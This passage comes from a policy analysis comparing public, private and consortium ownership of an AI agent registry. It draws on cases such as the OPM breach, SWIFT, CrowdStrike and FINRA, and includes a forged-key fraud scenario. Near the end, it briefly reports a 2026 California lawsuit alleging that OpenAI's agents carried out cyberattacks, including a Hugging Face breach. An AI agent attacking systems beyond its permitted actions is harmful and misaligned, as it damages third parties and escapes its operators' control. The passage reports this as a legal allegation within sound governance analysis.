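The OPM breach did more lasting harm than any of these outages. OPM keeps personnel files for the US government, including background checks that cover applicants' debts, drug use and relatives. The intruders got in around May 2014. In November OPM's inspector general reported that eleven major systems lacked a valid security authorisation and suggested that OPM consider shutting them down, but OPM kept them running. The intruders copied 4.2 million personnel records in December and, the following March, millions of people's fingerprints, which can't be replaced.

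Estonia handled its problem much better. In late August 2017 researchers warned officials that someone with enough computing power could work out a card's secret key from its public one. The prime minister told the public within a week. The government took a risk by waiting until November to block the weak cards, but by then people could update them online, and no misuse has come to light.

#### Ownership or concentration

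Six famous failures can't show which kind of owner is safer, and it would be unfair to compare a company's outage with a government's data breach. Comparing like with like removes much of the apparent difference. In 2017 thieves took the records of about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a private credit bureau that had left a known software flaw unrepaired. The air traffic network failed much as AWS had, when an unnoticed fault created more work than the system could handle. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists five companies, including Microsoft and Apple, that had unrelated outages in the same week. That cluster is weak evidence of a trend. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Americans filed more outage complaints that week than in any other week of the past year, but that the 30-day total of three major outages was below the usual five.

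Concentration better explains why some failures spread so far. Suppose an agent registry is down for ten hours a year. Dividing its work among ten equally unreliable registries would not reduce the total hours of service lost, but an outage would rarely affect all suppliers at once. Letting every supplier use a second registry would help much more, provided agents register with both. Each registry is down about 0.11% of the time, so if the two fail independently, both will be down at once for only about 40 seconds a year.

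Independence is hard to achieve because two registries might rent servers from the same cloud company. The chip flaw that affected Estonia's ID cards also affected other countries' ID cards and many private companies' laptops. Estonians with Mobile-ID, which stores its keys on a phone's SIM card, could keep signing in.

Mir's *Outage Chaos* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, identifies dependence on a few cloud companies as the problem and recommends antitrust enforcement and interoperability rules. These measures would help, though a small registry may not be able to afford engineers on duty all night. Ownership matters indirectly, through its effect on concentration. A government that sets up one national registry and requires everyone to use it creates the same concentration that antitrust law tries to prevent in private markets.

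### Oversight

Anyone can request records from an American federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, though agencies can withhold some for reasons such as national security. Inspectors general audit the agencies, and Congress can question their leaders. Less than three weeks after air traffic controllers' systems failed on 13 November 2026, committees in both houses held hearings. *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy acknowledged shortcomings in the government's oversight of its contractor.

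The public also got two accounts of the failure to compare. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The head of the aviation agency blamed a badly installed router and a flaw in a fibre-optic line (MPR News, 2026, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*). He also testified that a contractor had accidentally set off the failure while trying to fix a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). Both accounts may be true, but L3Harris's puts more of the blame on the equipment, while the agency head's puts more on whoever installed it.

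But being able to see a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. OPM's auditors had warned about its security for years.

Outsiders can demand much less from a company. A bank that spends millions with a cloud provider can put a right of inspection in its contract, but the packaging workshop has to accept the standard terms. Microsoft's email and office services failed for nearly a day in November 2026, and eight days later the company gave customers a report on the cause (Microsoft, 2026). The report described a hidden defect that appeared under a combination of ordinary conditions, but the standard legal terms at the front disclaim any warranty about the information in it.

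A legislature could let regulators inspect a private agent registry without the state having to buy it. Since January 2025, a European law has given financial regulators a similar power over technology suppliers that banks and insurers depend on. In November 2025 the regulators named 19 such suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate, but mostly they can only recommend changes to how it works.

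O'Reilly, a technology publisher who studies what AI companies should disclose, suggests that regulators focus on the points where they can observe AI in use, as banks watch card payments for fraud. Protocols offer such points, but an open protocol makes only the format of messages public. The company that carries the messages can still keep them private, so a regulator would need a legal right to see them.

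A consortium's members can usually inspect its accounts and vote on its rules, while outsiders can do only what those rules or the law allow. Members may also use their votes against outsiders. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, which writes a widely used American electrical code, was about to approve plastic pipes for protecting wires. Makers of steel pipes, keeping to the association's voting rules, recruited 230 people to join and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued and won an antitrust verdict against the steel company Allied Tube, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1988. If an agent registry let members buy votes, they could likewise take control of it without breaking its rules and, for example, set a test that only their own agents passed.

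#### When the operator watches its users

An operator that can see much of what agents do may use that information for other purposes. In 2020 Singapore's government promised to use data from its COVID app, TraceTogether, only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also get the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited police use to serious crimes. Police would have just as much reason to want the records of a state-run agent registry.

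Governments also demand records from privately owned operators. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began subpoenaing records from SWIFT, the bank-owned company that carries most international payment messages. The public learned of this only in 2006, when newspapers reported it. In 2010 the European Union and the United States agreed on rules under which Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request.

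### Accountability

The data thefts from OPM and Equifax allow a fairly direct comparison of public and private accountability. OPM's director resigned five weeks after the agency disclosed the breach, and Equifax's chief executive left less than three weeks after his company did. OPM and its contractor later settled for $63 million, or $2.85 per victim. Equifax's settlement set aside up to $425 million for consumers, or $2.89 per victim. The amounts are close partly by chance, because the settlements had different conditions, but neither owner paid much per victim.

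#### Suing a government

People can sue the US government for damages only where Congress has allowed it. The law that permits most negligence claims excludes those arising from misrepresentation. In 1961 the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to a couple who had overpaid for a house after relying on a careless federal appraisal. The same exclusion would probably bar a claim by a supplier that relied on a careless confirmation from a federal agent registry.

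Other countries can be more generous. In 2009 Britain's company register wrongly recorded that Taylor & Sons, a Welsh engineering firm, was being wound up. The order concerned a different company, Taylor & Son. The registrar corrected the entry within days, but credit agencies had already passed it on. Suppliers withdrew credit and the firm collapsed. In 2015 the High Court held the registrar liable. A legislature that sets up a state agent registry could write a similar right into law, letting the workshop claim for orders lost after a mistaken removal.

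#### Suing a company

A company has no such immunity, but it can limit its liability by contract. Delta Air Lines says the CrowdStrike outage cost it $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability below $10 million, according to Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that CrowdStrike relies on contract terms that limit what it owes and exclude indirect losses. Courts often refuse to apply such limits to gross negligence. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence by CrowdStrike, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

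United Airlines' insurer argues that third parties have already fully compensated the airline for its losses from the CrowdStrike outage, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. In June 2025, however, a federal judge dismissed a suit that a group of passengers had brought against CrowdStrike. People harmed by an agent may likewise have no contract with the company whose system failed.

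Many American contracts also make small claims harder to pursue by sending disputes to private arbitration and forbidding customers to combine their claims. In *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), a restaurant wanted to challenge card fees as an abuse of monopoly. The economic evidence would have cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, and the most the restaurant could win was $38,549. The Supreme Court enforced the contract anyway. The workshop would be unlikely to go to arbitration over a €900 gearbox, even if thousands of other customers had lost the same amount.

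A state isn't bound by a contract it didn't sign. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the Hugging Face breach. The state alleges that the company tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The paper adds that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but cannot establish who is legally responsible for it. An attorney general can investigate that question with powers that the workshop lacks.

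#### Suing or removing a consortium

Rivals who set standards together risk breaking antitrust law, as the steel makers did, and an American company that wins such a case can collect three times its losses. The threat of these damages discourages capture but could also make a consortium too timid. If AI developers and banks agreed to refuse every unregistered agent, a start-up could call that a boycott. A 2004 law reduces the damages for standards bodies that notify the government of their work, but not for the companies that take part. Published criteria and an independent appeal would make such a refusal easier to defend.

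Expelling a member from a private body becomes a constitutional issue when the law requires membership. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, is private, but most American brokerage firms must join it to operate. It tried to expel one of them, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track hearing. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC could review the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't wield that much government power without government supervision. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The same month, it upheld a private company's role in running a federal telephone subsidy because the FCC keeps control of the important decisions.

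If Congress required every agent to register with a consortium, the consortium would probably need a public agency that could review its expulsions before they became final. A short emergency suspension might be easier to defend in court, though the FINRA ruling did not settle that.

Courts have generally protected FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokers, from damages claims over its regulatory work, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover it. A consortium with public powers could therefore be immune from such claims, as a government agency often is, while keeping its records private like a company. Any law that gives an agent registry such powers should also open its records to the public and let people harmed by its mistakes claim compensation.

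### SWIFT and the states around it

SWIFT shows how far a consortium can stay independent of governments. It is a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks and used by more than 11,000 institutions. It carries payment instructions but doesn't hold the money. The National Bank of Belgium leads its oversight, with other central banks taking part, and they have relied mainly on persuasion.

In March 2012 the European Union banned SWIFT from serving sanctioned Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. It reconnected most of them in 2016 after the nuclear agreement with Iran. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and threatened to punish companies that served those banks. European law told European companies not to comply with the renewed American sanctions, but SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again, saying it did so to protect the stability of the financial system. In March 2022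 the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks after the invasion of Ukraine, and later added others, including Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

SWIFT adopted these policies under government pressure, not by a vote of its members. It had to obey the EU because it is based there, and it could hardly defy the United States because its members need access to dollars. An international registry of agents would face the same pressure. If a powerful country ordered the registry to drop every agent from a rival country, moving its headquarters would help little as long as its members did business in the country that gave the order.

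Countries that fear exclusion build alternatives. Russia began developing its own messaging system in 2014, after politicians first proposed cutting it off from SWIFT. The same reaction could split agents into blocs that don't recognise each other's identifiers. Founding members could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that the registry will exclude a whole country only under a published legal order, and that excluded principals can take their records elsewhere.

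### One forged authorisation

Suppose that on a Friday evening a thief steals the secret key a registry uses to sign its confirmations. The thief then forges a confirmation that authorises a new bank account for a large parts supplier. Over the weekend 5,000 agents, including the workshop's, find the signature valid and pay €900 each into that account, for a total loss of €4.5 million.

Thieves did something similar through SWIFT in February 2016. They broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and sent 35 payment orders, worth nearly $1 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank held dollars. SWIFT's network accepted the orders because they carried valid credentials. The New York bank blocked 30 of them, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and Bangladesh has struggled to recover it. The thieves struck just before the weekend in Bangladesh,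 which delayed the response.

The registry might not notice the fraud, because agents can check a signature without contacting it and its logs could look normal. The bank that receives 5,000 payments into a new account has the best chance of spotting it, whoever owns the registry. If the bank misses it, the real supplier may find out on Monday, when customers ask about goods it has no record of selling.

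To stop the fraud, someone has to cancel the key and freeze the account. Any registry with staff on duty can cancel its own key, but agents that rarely check for cancelled keys will keep paying. A government can order a bank within its territory to freeze the account, but needs help if the money has gone abroad. A private registry has to persuade the bank to act. A consortium that includes banks could require them to freeze suspect accounts when it alerts them. This might make it the fastest model across borders, if no vote is needed first.

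The workshop's chance of getting its €900 back depends heavily on the law and the contract. If it paid a private registry €50 a year under terms that limit liability to one year's fees, it could claim at most €50. An American federal registry might owe it nothing because of the misrepresentation rule. A consortium could agree to share such losses, and with 150 members an equal split would cost each €30,000. But members have little reason to offer this to outsiders unless suppliers insist on it.

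A legislature can also make banks reimburse fraud victims under any of the three models. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into making domestic payments. The limit is £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. The rule covers consumers, charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees. The workshop has a dozen, so the rule would not cover it even in Britain. It is unclear whether the rule applies when a fraudster tricks the customer's agent.

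After the theft, the head of a public registry would probably have to explain it to legislators. A company's managers would answer to investors, to any regulator with authority over them and perhaps to a court. A consortium's board would answer first to its members, some of whom might have lost nothing. The consortium could blame its technical contractor, which might never have promised the workshop anything.

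The table below describes each model without special legislation. A good law or contract could change almost every entry.

| Test | Public | Private | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | One national system can become a single point of failure, and fixes may wait for budgets | Fast repairs, but a popular provider can also become a single point of failure | Members can back each other up if their systems are really separate |
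| Oversight | Records, audits and hearings, with a risk of surveillance | Contracts, regulators and court orders, with little access for small customers | Good access for members and little for outsiders, with a risk of capture |
| Accountability | Voters and legislators can remove leaders, but immunity may block claims | Victims can sue, but contracts may cap damages or require arbitration | Rivals can sue under antitrust law, but members may blame each other |
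| Control across borders | Strong at home, weak abroad | Follows the laws of every country where it does business | Wide reach, but powerful states can force it to exclude users |
| Forged authorisation | Can order a freeze at home, and may owe victims nothing | Can cancel the key at once, and may owe only a year's fees | Can freeze accounts at all its member banks, and pays what its rulebook promises |
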